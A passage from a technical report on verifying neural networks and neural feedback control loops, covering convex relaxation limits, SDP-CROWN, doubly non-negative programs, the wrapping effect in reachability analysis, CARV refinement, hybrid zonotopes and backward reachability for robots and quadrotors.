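Linear relaxations have a gap for a different reason, which is that they replace each activation function separately with a convex region. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts the linear-programming verifiers of the time, including CROWN, into one framework of such relaxations. The smallest convex region for a ReLU is the triangle, so no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron. The paper also proves that methods based on dual problems have the same limit.

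For the two identical neurons from the first section, CROWN bounds y₁ − y₂ above on [−1, 1] by (x + 1)/2 − θx, whose maximum is ½ + |½ − θ|. The best slope, θ = ½, gives 0.5, which is also the linear program's bound, while the true value is 0.

Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the framework's best linear program for many image classifiers. This program certified only slightly larger input changes than a faster existing method. The smallest changes that fooled the networks in simulated attacks were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. Better slopes or faster solvers could therefore close little of the gap.

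The limit doesn't apply to methods that split neurons or inputs, as in branch and bound, or to semidefinite relaxations, which Salman and colleagues place outside their framework. Some methods that treat neurons one at a time are also exempt. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation of a single neuron that keeps its inputs separate instead of using only their weighted sum.

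For example, let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. Since neither input exceeds 1, y also satisfies

y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the triangle allows an output of 1, but the second of these inequalities forces it to 0, the true value. A fast algorithm based on such inequalities verified more than the best possible algorithm within the framework.

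### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN uses a semidefinite relaxation to improve CROWN's affine bounds when the inputs lie in a ball. Ordinary CROWN first encloses the ball in a box. For the sum of n ReLUs on a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, the box gives

y₁ + … + yₙ ≤ ½(x₁ + … + xₙ) + ½nρ.

The constant can be reduced by a factor of √n. Since max(0, x) − ½x = ½|x|, the smallest valid constant is the maximum of ½(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) over the ball, which is ½√n ρ. For two neurons on the unit disc, this lowers the bound on y₁ + y₂ from 1.707 to 1.414, the exact maximum.

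For a ball with centre x̂, any output weights c and any slopes g, Chiu and colleagues prove that

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0) and λ is any positive number. This λ is the multiplier on the ball constraint. It is the only new parameter per layer, so the method stays almost as cheap as CROWN. Away from zero the bound can be loose. For the neuron on [−2, 0], setting c = −1, g = 0 and λ = ½ gives y ≤ ¼, the same error as before.

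Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN only on image classifiers, using 200 images per network. On their largest network, with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN proved that 63.5 per cent of images were correctly classified and robust. α-CROWN, which optimises CROWN's slopes, proved this for 2.5 per cent. Simulated attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5 per cent. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN.

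On the one network small enough for a direct comparison, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5 per cent of the images, a full semidefinite relaxation 53 per cent, and GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to branch and bound, 41 per cent. These results don't support Chiu and colleagues' description of SDP-CROWN as close in tightness to full semidefinite programs. SDP-CROWN was far faster, at 2.5 seconds per image against about 18 minutes for the semidefinite relaxation. Chiu and colleagues trained all the networks to respond weakly to input changes, which makes them easier to verify.

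The theorem extends to ellipsoids, so in a control loop the method would suit reachable sets described that way. It offers less for the boxes that Reach-LP usually propagates, because CROWN can use boxes without enlarging them.

### Input bounds and cuts

Other methods keep the semidefinite program and add constraints that remove some of its false solutions.

**Bounds on neuron inputs.** The interval constraint used for a single neuron also limits the error of neurons in deeper layers, once bounds on their inputs are known. The same bounds show which neurons are always on or always off. Replacing those neurons with the identity or zero, respectively, removes their error, including the error of ¼ for the neuron with inputs in [−2, 0].

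Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds in deep layers. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) instead uses semidefinite programs to compute a polytope around each hidden layer's outputs, one facet direction at a time. Linear programs over this polytope then bound the next layer's inputs. The facet directions include the coordinate axes and the directions that the next layer's weights amplify most. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, this narrowed the neurons' intervals by an average of 39.3 per cent in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9 per cent in the sixth. Adding directions for pairs of neurons raised the reduction in the deepest layer to 96–98 per cent but required more computation.

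**Linear cuts in layer-wise programs.** The upper edge of the triangle is the standard linear cut. Chiu and colleagues credit Batten and colleagues (2021) with combining linear cuts with a layer-based semidefinite relaxation. A layer-based relaxation replaces the single large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires the matrices to agree where they overlap. The bound stays the same if no constraint multiplies neurons from layers further apart, since the missing entries can always be filled in without creating a negative eigenvalue. However, this relaxation rules out pairwise constraints between distant layers.

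**Non-convex cuts.** The semidefinite relaxation guarantees X ≥ x² but drops the opposite inequality, X ≤ x², which is not convex. A non-convex cut restores part of it as an either-or condition. In the earlier example on [−1, 4], the relaxed maximum of y − 0.8x was 1.025, at x = 0.75 and X = 6.25. Every real x satisfies one of two conditions:

- x ≤ 0.75 and (x + 1)(0.75 − x) ≥ 0
- x ≥ 0.75 and (x − 0.75)(4 − x) ≥ 0

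Under either condition, X can't exceed the true square, 0.5625, at x = 0.75. Solving the program once for each condition lowers the bound from 1.025 to 0.8001, compared with a true maximum of 0.8.

The new solution may violate X ≤ x² somewhere else, so one adds another cut there and solves again. Ma and Sojoudi proposed non-convex cuts for these relaxations in 2020. If each alternative is solved as a separate program, each new cut can double the number of programs, as in branch and bound.

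### Products that cannot be negative

A ReLU splits its input s into a positive part p = max(0, s) and a negative part n = p − s. Both parts are nonnegative, and at least one is zero, so pn = 0. For two neurons, all four products p₁p₂, p₁n₂, n₁p₂ and n₁n₂ must be nonnegative. The ordinary semidefinite relaxation drops these conditions, and the pairwise constraint restores only p₁n₂ + n₁p₂ ≥ 0, so one of these two matrix entries can be negative if the other is large enough to keep the sum nonnegative.

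This is what happens when a ReLU is applied twice. At the relaxed optimum, the entry for p₁n₂ is −0.39 and the entry for n₁p₂ is 0.39, so their sum is zero. Requiring p₁n₂ ≥ 0 separately removes the gap. In vectors, the requirement is

**y₁**·(**y₂** − **y₁**) ≥ 0.

The vector **y₂** also lies on the sphere with **y₁** as its diameter, and **y₁** is the only point on that sphere that satisfies the inequality. The second neuron therefore leaves its input unchanged, as it should, and the relaxation again gives 1.6.

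The same kind of constraint helps in two of the earlier examples. For the two neurons on the square with ε = 1, the semidefinite optimum has n₁n₂ = −0.207, so requiring nonnegative products removes that solution. For the neuron on [−1, 4], the solution with y = 1 at x = 0 has (x + 1)(y − x) = −1, although both factors are nonnegative for the actual neuron. Requiring this product to be nonnegative lowers the bound at x = 0 to 0.8, the same as the triangle's.

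### Completely positive and doubly non-negative programs

Extending this approach gives an exact formulation. Its vector z contains the positive and negative parts of all neurons and inputs, along with the slack in each input constraint, such as x − l, so all its entries are nonnegative. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms vvᵀ in which every vector v has only nonnegative entries. Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that the relaxation has no gap if the matrix must be completely positive.

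To see why, write each vector in the sum as v = (ζ, z), where ζ is its first entry. The top left entry of the matrix is 1, so the squares of all the ζ add up to 1.

1. The matrix entry for pn is the sum of the products pn from the separate terms. This sum must be zero, and none of its terms is negative, so pn = 0 in every term.
2. The network's weights give linear equations of the form a·z = b. The program includes each equation and its square, which require Σζ(a·z) = b and Σ(a·z)² = b². It follows that Σ(a·z − bζ)² = b² − 2b² + b² = 0, so a·z = bζ in every term.
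3. Dividing z by ζ therefore gives a genuine run of the network. The matrix gives each run a weight of ζ², and its objective value is a weighted average over genuine runs, which can't exceed the best one. Terms with ζ = 0 don't affect a linear objective.

In an ordinary semidefinite program, the vectors can have negative entries. Positive and negative products can then cancel in the first step, and the argument fails.

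The completely positive program is convex, but it is still NP-hard, and so is merely testing whether a matrix is completely positive. A doubly non-negative program keeps two simpler conditions: the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix satisfies both. The converse also holds for matrices with up to four rows but can fail for larger ones. When the task is to bound a maximum from above, the order is therefore

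true maximum = completely positive bound ≤ doubly non-negative bound ≤ semidefinite bound.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out the condition on the entries produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴ in Brown's experiments.

### A low-rank solver for the tighter program

A doubly non-negative program is an SDP that also requires every matrix entry to be non-negative, so it quickly becomes too large for standard solvers. *(DNN)²* uses Burer–Monteiro factorisation, which replaces the matrix with a product YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, this reduces the number of entries from a million to 2,000. The factorisation makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. In a maximisation problem, the value there can be too low to be a valid upper bound, so the method needs a separate proof that it has found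 the global optimum.

The proof consists of multipliers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. In earlier uses of the factorisation, the multipliers at a solution were usually unique, so checking that one set was enough. Here many products are zero at once, and many sets of multipliers fit the same solution. The set that the solver returns may give a negative eigenvalue even when another set would not. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue.

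They tested the method on small ReLU networks with random weights, none of them in a control loop. With two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, the method found the exact answer for 95 of 100 networks, and the search certified each of these answers. On wider and deeper networks, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The two-column version found its optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the architecture. The procedure never certified a wrong optimum.

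The solver was slower than a standard one on the smallest problems, but its running time grew much more slowly with problem size, and the standard solver ran out of memory on larger problems. The comparison used an artificial network with all weights equal to 1 and a single input point, and it excluded the certificate search, which in the current version is a semidefinite program as large as the original. Until that search takes less computation, a certified bound will require about as much computation as before. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

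### Fitted constraints for tanh and coupled constraints for ReLU

For tanh, Khalife and colleagues keep the constraint on the output's range but replace the loose sector constraint with quadratic inequalities fitted to the curve. They sample points on and off the curve, then solve a small optimisation problem to find a quadratic that is positive at the points on the curve and negative at the others. Because this checks only the sampled points, they then verify each inequality with a sum-of-squares certificate, an identity like the multiplier proofs in this report but with polynomial multipliers. For this verification, they replace tanh with polynomials and allow for the approximation error. The resulting nine constraints hold for inputs between −20 and 20.

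They compared the bounds on randomly generated networks of 27 sizes, with 100 networks of each size. Using only the generic sector and range constraints widened the output intervals by 38.7 to 94.8 per cent. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were on average 7.9 per cent narrower than those from the fitted constraints. With 64 per layer, the fitted constraints gave narrower intervals than α-CROWN at every depth and input size, but took 378 seconds on the largest networks, compared with about 22 for α-CROWN.

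On a trained aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the bounds were only 1.2 per cent tighter than α-CROWN's and took 28.5 seconds to compute instead of 3.6. Khalife and colleagues bounded only the controller's output over a fixed set of inputs and did not include the aircraft's dynamics.

For ReLU networks, they keep the exact description of each neuron and add multipliers for groups of up to ten neurons. These multipliers put nonnegative weights on the products of positive and negative parts, so the constraint is the same as in a doubly non-negative program, but applies only to neurons in the same group. The table gives the average width of the first output's interval over the ACAS Xu networks, for one standard set of inputs. NNV is a reachability tool that propagates sets through the network.

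| Method | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| Exact ReLU constraints with interval bounds | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| The same with grouped neurons | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same with polytope bounds on neurons | 93.1 | 258 s per bound |

Grouping the neurons reduces the width by 30 per cent but takes 29 times as long. The polytope bounds reduce it by another 27 per cent and add little to the final program's running time, although the table leaves out the time to compute them. Even without the semidefinite program, passing the polytope bounds to α-CROWN narrowed its intervals by about 33 per cent.

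These tests also cover the networks alone. The only closed-loop example from Khalife and colleagues is a car suspension with a saturating actuator and no neural network. The double integrator needed 48 semidefinite programs for six steps. At 258 seconds each, 48 programs for a network the size of ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons, would take almost three and a half hours if solved one after another.

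## Errors that grow with the time horizon

Reach-SDP and Reach-LP compute each bound from the previous one, so they treat any unreachable states in the previous bound as possible starting states for the next step. In the double integrator comparison by Everett and colleagues, every method's bounds became looser as the number of steps grew. Bounds can loosen this way even when each step, taken alone, is as tight as the chosen kind of set allows.

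### A linear loop bounded with boxes

To isolate the effect, we can replace the network on the double integrator with the linear law u = −0.4x₁ − x₂. The loop then has no neurons, so there is nothing to relax. One step is

x₁(t+1) = 0.8x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = −0.4x₁(t).

Let M be the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0). Its eigenvalues are 0.4 ± 0.2i, and both have absolute value √0.2 ≈ 0.447. The reachable set therefore rotates and, in the long run, shrinks by a factor of about 0.447 per step.

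Now suppose we enclose the set in a new box after every step. If the current box has half-widths h₁ and h₂, the smallest box around its image has half-widths

0.8h₁ + 0.5h₂ and 0.4h₁.

These are the absolute values of the entries of M. The matrix they form has eigenvalues 1 and −0.2, and the boxes stop shrinking because the larger eigenvalue is 1. The table starts from half-widths of 0.25, as in the earlier double integrator cases. The centre's position doesn't affect the widths because the loop is linear.

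| Step | Half-widths of the recomputed box | Half-widths of the smallest box around the true set | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3250, 0.1000 | 0.3250, 0.1000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3100, 0.1300 | 0.2100, 0.1300 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3130, 0.1240 | 0.1030, 0.0840 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.3124, 0.1252 | 0.0404, 0.0412 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 0.3125, 0.1250 | 0.0117, 0.0162 | 206 |

The excess arises because a box does not preserve the link between position and velocity, as the second step shows. With the starting box centred at the origin, the true set after one step is a slanted parallelogram. Its rightmost corner is at (0.325, −0.1), which the loop sends to a position of 0.21. In the true set, a large positive position always comes with a negative velocity, and the two partly cancel. The box around the parallelogram also has a corner at (0.325, 0.1), which no starting state reaches. The next position from there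 would be 0.31, so the second box has to extend that far.

*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) calls this mechanism by its usual name, the wrapping effect. Like the error from bounding the network and the plant separately, it comes from treating linked quantities as independent. The wrapping effect loses the link between two states from one step to the next, while separate bounding loses the link between state and control within one step.

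An area ratio of 206 is an error of 205 in the measure used earlier. The published errors for the trained network over five steps were 207 for Reach-SDP and 1,590 for Reach-LP, each with one cell. Splitting the linear loop's starting box into 4 × 4 cells lowers its ratio to about 20, and the published errors with 16 cells were 12 for Reach-SDP and 34 for Reach-LP. So the shape of the sets can by itself produce errors of the published size. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the published error came from the shape, because the trained network is a different controller and its relaxation adds further errors.

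Partitioning reduces this kind of error slowly. A k × k partition divides the excess half-width on each side by k. Bringing the area ratio below 2 for a loop with no network takes a 38 × 38 grid (1,444 cells).

### Choosing other shapes

If the bounding polygon also has facets in the directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, it preserves some of the dependence between position and velocity. Hu and colleagues chose the resulting eight facet directions for Reach-SDP. For the linear loop, recomputing the eight offsets at each step gives half-widths of 0.0329 and 0.0242 after five steps, and the area ratio falls from 206 to 4.2.

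This requires eight optimisation problems per step instead of four, or 40 in total. The 4 × 4 grid of boxes requires 320 and leaves a ratio of 20, so for this loop, adding two pairs of facets reduces the error more than using 16 cells. In the long run, the polygon shrinks by a factor of about 0.55 per step, compared with the true factor of 0.447, so the error still grows, but much more slowly than with boxes.

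Everett and colleagues tested Reach-LP on the double integrator with 4, 8 and 35 facets, using a different starting set from their main comparison. The computed reachable sets became tighter as the number of facets increased, and the running time grew in proportion to that number. They show this in a plot and give no error values.

On a linear loop, bounding a·x exactly at step 5 requires a facet at step 4 in the direction aM, one at step 3 in the direction aM², and so on. For example, to bound the position x₁ exactly at step 5, the facet at step 4 must bound 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂. With a network in the loop, M changes from one region of states to the next, so no short list of directions is exact everywhere. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* therefore adapts the directions to the loop as the analysis proceeds.

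An ellipse can suit a rotating set better than any fixed polygon. For the linear loop, let

V(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² + ¼x₂².

Substituting the next state gives V(x(t+1)) = 0.2V(x(t)). The loop therefore maps the ellipse V ≤ v exactly onto the smaller ellipse V ≤ 0.2v, and repeated steps add no error. The only error comes from enclosing the starting box in an ellipse of this family. The smallest such ellipse has v = 0.266 and fits badly, since the box around it has 19 times the area of the starting box. After five steps the ratio is 2.0. It later rises and falls as the true set rotates, but it doesn't keep growing. When Reach-SDP uses ellipsoids, its solver makes each one as small as possible, but the smallest ellipsoid doesn't always give the least error over many steps.

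### Bounding several steps in one problem

Another way to avoid the error is to compute the bound at step t directly from the initial set, without drawing boxes in between. For the linear loop, this means using M⁵ in place of five separate steps, which gives the exact half-widths in the last row of the table. In 2021, Everett and colleagues listed such a method among their directions for future work.

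With a network in the loop, we connect t copies of the network and the plant in sequence and treat the chain as one function of x(0). Rober and How call a bound computed this way symbolic, and a bound computed from the previous step's box concrete. When applied to the whole chain, CROWN returns two affine functions of x(0) that enclose x(t). Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) compare the two approaches theoretically in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* and argue for bounding the whole chain, because errors compound when the analysis repeats a one-step bound.

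For linear programs, the multi-step bound can't be worse than the step-by-step bound if both approaches use the same linear inequalities for every neuron. In the step-by-step approach, the second program lets x(1) be any point in the box computed at step 1, whereas the combined program allows only the points in that box that the relaxed first step can produce from some x(0). The combined program therefore maximises over a subset of the region, so its maximum can't be larger.

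The combined bound is still not exact, because it relaxes the neurons in every copy of the network. It also takes much more computation than bounding each step separately. Everett and colleagues quote a running time for CROWN that grows with the square of the number of layers, so a chain of 52 copies takes about 52², or 2,704, times as long as one step, compared with 52 times as long for 52 separate steps.

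### Refining only where a constraint is threatened

A loose bound does no harm if it stays clear of the avoid set. Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification (CARV), the algorithm of Rober and How, uses this to decide when a multi-step bound is worth computing. It works through the horizon as follows:

1. Compute the next box from the previous one. If it satisfies the safety constraints, accept it, however loose it is.
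2. If it violates a constraint, look back over at most k steps for a box that an earlier refinement has already tightened, and bound the current step directly from there.
3. If the violation remains, rebuild the sequence from the initial set in jumps of up to k steps.
4. If the rebuilt box still violates the constraint, report that the loop could not be verified.

For example, with k = 15 and a violation at step 40, the rebuilt sequence goes from step 0 to steps 10, 25 and 40. The bound passes through two intermediate boxes instead of 39, which reduces the wrapping effect but does not eliminate it.

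Rober and How first ran CARV on a double integrator with steps of 0.2 seconds, a network with hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 neurons, and a horizon of 30 steps. The position had to stay positive and the velocity above −1. The fifth box violated the safety constraints, but recomputing it directly from the initial set removed the violation.

The second test of CARV used a robot that drives at constant speed while the network sets its turning rate. The robot has to pass two circular obstacles within 52 steps. The test compared CARV with three alternatives: partitioning, a single multi-step computation over the whole horizon, and a hybrid method that alternates between short and long computations on a fixed schedule.

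| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | 20.79 s | 540.10 s |
| Whole horizon at once | 29.42 s | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule | 1.77 s, not verified | 9.71 s, not verified |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |

Partitioning split the robot's initial set into 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 cells, which required 33,696 one-step computations and filled all 32 gigabytes of memory. Rober and How found that grid by trial and error, so a better partition might take less time. On the robot, the fixed schedule took about as long as CARV but failed, because it refined at set times whether or not an obstacle was near.

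The user has to choose the limit k. In these experiments, once CARV succeeded with some value of k, it also succeeded with every larger value tested. The sets it returns are specific to one set of constraints, so if an obstacle moves into a region where CARV accepted a loose box, the user has to repeat the analysis.

### Exact sets with binary variables

Some representations of sets avoid the wrapping effect because they don't require enclosing the set in a simpler shape at each step. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gξ, where c is its centre, G is a matrix, and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. A linear plant with matrix M maps it to another zonotope, with centre Mc and matrix MG. For the linear loop, computing five steps this way is exact and requires only matrix multiplications.

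A ReLU bends the set, and the result is in general no longer a zonotope, or even convex. A hybrid zonotope can represent it by allowing some entries of ξ to take only the values −1 and 1, and by adding linear equations that the entries must satisfy. For one neuron with input x in [−1, 1], let β be such a two-valued entry and write

x = p − n, y = p, 0 ≤ p ≤ (1 + β)/2, 0 ≤ n ≤ (1 − β)/2.

If β = 1, then n must be 0 and y = x. If β = −1, then p must be 0 and y = 0. Together, these cases give exactly the two straight pieces of the ReLU graph. Slack variables turn the inequalities into equations.

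Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, prove that a hybrid zonotope can represent any ReLU network exactly, and use this to compute exact reachable sets of the loop, which the relaxation methods can't do. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* states that linear programming with partitioning can't compute exact reachable sets, and that methods which learn the reachable set from data give only a probabilistic guarantee.

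The description of the exact set grows at every step, because each neuron that can be either on or off adds a binary variable on each pass through the loop. The first Reach-SDP example had 17 ReLUs per step, counting the two that enforce the actuator limits, so six steps could need 102 binary variables. This growth is linear in the number of steps, but a description with 102 binary variables can represent up to 2¹⁰² convex pieces. Checking whether any of them meets an avoid set is a mixed-integer linear program, whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. The result is conclusive either way, because the exact set overlaps the avoid set exactly when some trajectory of the model reaches it.

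### Working backward from the obstacle

For obstacle avoidance, the analysis can also work backward from the obstacle, computing the states that lead to it. If none of these states is in the initial set, the loop is safe. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) presents such a method, BReach-LP, for linear plants.

A network can't simply be run in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 is consistent with every negative input, and the weight matrices may have no inverse. BReach-LP gets around this by first ignoring the network. Two sets of states are involved. The backreachable set contains every state from which some permitted control leads to the target in one step. The backprojection set, which is usually much smaller, contains the states from which the network's own control does so. To bound the backprojection set, the method takes these steps:

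1. Solve two linear programs per coordinate to find a box around the backreachable set, using only the limits on the control.
2. Apply CROWN to the network over this box, or over each cell of a partition of it, to obtain affine bounds on the control.
3. Solve two more linear programs per coordinate and cell, to find the smallest and largest values of that coordinate from which some control within the affine bounds leads to the target.

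The last step includes every state from which some control within the bounds leads to the obstacle, so it can't miss a state that leads there. For a goal set, the step would instead include only states from which every control within the bounds leads to the goal. The result would be an under-approximation, containing only states that are certain to reach the goal. The earlier backward method of Everett and colleagues computed under-approximations, which can't prove that a loop avoids an obstacle.

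### A robot that can pass on either side

The test case is a ground robot that moves in a plane according to x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where the network sets the velocity u. The obstacle is inside the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the robot approaches from the left. The network has two hidden layers of ten neurons and was trained to imitate a vector field that leads around the obstacle.

We can work out a one-dimensional version by hand. Suppose a robot moves only along the horizontal axis, where the horizontal component of the vector field is 1 + 2/x, clipped to [−1, 1], and its controller follows this formula exactly. The target is the interval [−1, 1]. With a control of at most 1 in either direction, the robot can reach the target from anywhere in [−2, 2], which is the backreachable set. We split this set at −1 and 1.

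On [−2, −1], the control satisfies

−x − 2 ≤ u ≤ −(8/9)x − 5/3.

The next position x + u is at most x/9 − 5/3, which never exceeds about −1.78 in this cell. No state in the cell can reach the target, so the linear program has no solution and we discard the cell. On [1, 2], the formula always exceeds 1, so the control is 1 and the robot moves to 2 or beyond, and we discard this cell too. Only [−1, 1] is left, so a robot on this line can be in the obstacle only if it was there one step earlier. Repeating the calculation can't enlarge the interval, so a robot that starts outside the obstacle is safe for any horizon.

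The bounds on the network are essential here. If we knew only that u lies between −1 and 1, the interval would grow by 1 on each side at every step, reaching [−5, 5] after four steps. A robot starting between −5.5 and −4.5 would fail the check.

Forward and backward analysis can give different answers for a robot moving in the plane. Rober, Everett and How first centred the starting box at (−5, 1), above the horizontal axis. All trajectories passed above the obstacle, and Reach-LP, the forward method, proved the robot safe. They then centred the box at (−5, 0), so that some starting states led above the obstacle and others below it. Reach-LP covered the nine steps in 0.5 seconds, but the result was inconclusive because its sets contained both groups of trajectories and everything between them, including the obstacle. BReach-LP, the backward method, proved the robot safe over the same nine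 steps in 2.35 seconds, with the backreachable set split into 4 × 4 cells.

Partitioning the initial set doesn't easily fix the forward analysis. A cut would have to follow the boundary between the two groups exactly, and only the trained network determines where that boundary is. Any cell that crosses it contains states from both groups.

The network's continuity also explains why a convex set fits so poorly. Each true reachable set is connected, because the initial set is connected and the loop has no jumps. If the robot is safe, the set must bend around the obstacle to link the upper group with the lower one, and a single convex set can't follow that bend. The bend is probably on the left, since the horizontal component of the vector field is zero at (−2, 0) and a robot that turns to neither side would slow down there.

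As a further check, Rober, Everett and How trained a faulty controller that steers some states toward the obstacle. Simulated trajectories hit the obstacle within six steps. The fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the initial set, so the analysis correctly did not certify the controller.

### Carrying constraints backward through several steps

BReach-LP uses each backward box as the target for the next, so the wrapping effect appears here as well. A state may lead into the previous box without leading to the obstacle. ReBReach-LP, from the same paper, adds a second pass whose linear programs contain the states and controls of every step up to the obstacle. Each state must lie in the box found for its step, each control must satisfy its affine bounds, and the last state must lie in the obstacle. The neurons aren't variables, so the programs stay small, with at most 15 variables for five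 steps of the double integrator.

On the double integrator, with the network of two five-neuron layers from the Reach-LP comparison, the second pass reduced the final error from 21.96 to 2.74 but multiplied the running time by 2.5.

In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) extended this work with HyBReach-LP, which includes the multi-step constraints in the first pass and needs no second pass. They also sped up all three algorithms by reusing the problem set-up and skipping programs that can't change the result.

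| Algorithm | Final error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 0.855 |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 0.838 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 1.425 |

HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP and has about a fifth of the error. ReBReach-LP gives even tighter bounds, probably because its second pass relaxes the network over the smaller boxes from the first pass.

Some error remains even with 100 × 100 cells, because the constraints require a state to pass through a box at each step. A trajectory of the relaxed system can pass through the corners of these boxes without ever entering the true backprojection sets. More cells tighten the network's bounds, but the constraints still use boxes. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) avoids boxes. For a ReLU network and a linear plant, it gives a formula for the exact one-step backward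 set as a hybrid zonotope, which again adds binary variables.

HyBReach-LP also proved the ground robot safe in 2.0 seconds with 12 cells chosen by a guided partitioner. The choice of cells matters much more when there are more states. For a simplified quadrotor with three position and three velocity states, proving that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle required a uniform grid with at least five cells per coordinate, or 15,625 in total. This took 3,796 seconds with the original set-up and 1,365 seconds with the faster one. Guided partitioning with 750 cells took 28 seconds.

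The first backward set for the quadrotor lay inside the target. As in the one-dimensional example, all earlier sets must then lie inside the target too, so the analysis could stop after one step. But the target limits each velocity component to between −1 and 1, as well as the positions, so the proof doesn't cover a quadrotor that flies into the obstacle with a velocity component outside that range.

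### A flaw found by looking backward

Rober, Katz and colleagues also analysed a nonlinear version of the ground robot, in which the network commands a speed and a heading angle. They encoded the ReLU network exactly with binary variables and enclosed the plant's products and trigonometric functions between piecewise-linear bounds. None of the backward sets over nine steps intersected the initial set, which again proved the robot safe.

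But the sets extended farther to the right at each step, whereas for the linear robot they had stayed near the obstacle. This meant that some states to the right of the obstacle led the robot back into it, which simulations confirmed. The training data expressed headings as angles from 0 to 2π, both of which point right. The correct angle is near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so between the two its output must pass through π, which points left, toward the obstacle.

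The initial set was on the left, so the proof was unaffected. If the angles had run from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the left of the obstacle. The backward sets would then have reached the initial set, and the system would have been classified as unsafe.

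## A quadrotor, a space station and deeper networks: what the computation costs

Hu and colleagues also tested Reach-SDP on a quadrotor, whose state consists of three positions and three velocities. Its pitch angle θ, roll angle φ and thrust τ determine its acceleration:

v̇ₓ = g tan θ, v̇ᵧ = −g tan φ, v̇_z = τ − g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. These equations aren't linear in the angles, but they become linear if tan θ, tan φ and τ serve as the control inputs. The actuator limits carry over because the tangent increases with the angle. Angles between −20 and 20 degrees give inputs between −0.364 and 0.364, and the thrust ranges from 0 to 2g.

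The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Hu and colleagues trained it on 4,531 state-input pairs from a predictive controller that used the original nonlinear equations. Each control input needs two clipping neurons, so the vector v has 6 + 64 + 6 + 1 = 77 entries, compared with 20 for the cart.

### Ellipsoids and boxes in six dimensions

A box in six dimensions has 12 sides and would need 12 semidefinite programs per step. Extending the cart's eight directions to every pair of coordinates would raise the number to 72. Hu and colleagues used ellipsoids, which need only one program per step, or ten for one second of flight. But ellipsoids fit boxes less tightly as the dimension grows. The smallest ellipse around the cart's starting box had 1.57 times the box's area, while in six dimensions the smallest ellipsoid around a box has 17 times the box's volume.

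The quadrotor starts near position (4.7, 4.7, 3) with velocity (0.95, 0, 0), to within 0.05 for each position and 0.01 for each velocity. One second later, its position must be in the box [3.7, 4.1] × [2.5, 3.5] × [1.2, 2.6]. Until then, positions must stay between −5 and 5 and velocities between −1 and 1. Hu and colleagues report that Reach-SDP verified this specification, but no trajectory can satisfy it as printed. The second coordinate starts at 4.65 or higher and the velocity limit lets it fall by at most 1 in one second, so it can't get below 3.65, and the goal box ends at 3.5. Either the paper misprints the velocity limits or Hu and colleagues left them out of the check. The plots show only positions, so they don't settle which.

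Everett and colleagues bounded the same model with Reach-LP, using their own network with the same layer sizes. Computing boxes for twelve steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds, though their timing table lists 0.11 seconds for two seconds of flight. Hu and colleagues give no running time for the quadrotor, and neither paper measures the error of its quadrotor bounds, so we can't tell how much tightness Reach-LP traded for speed here.

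### Sensor and process noise in the linear bound

Suppose the network receives a noisy measurement y = x + ν instead of the state x, and a disturbance ω pushes the plant at every step:

x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(y) + c + ω.

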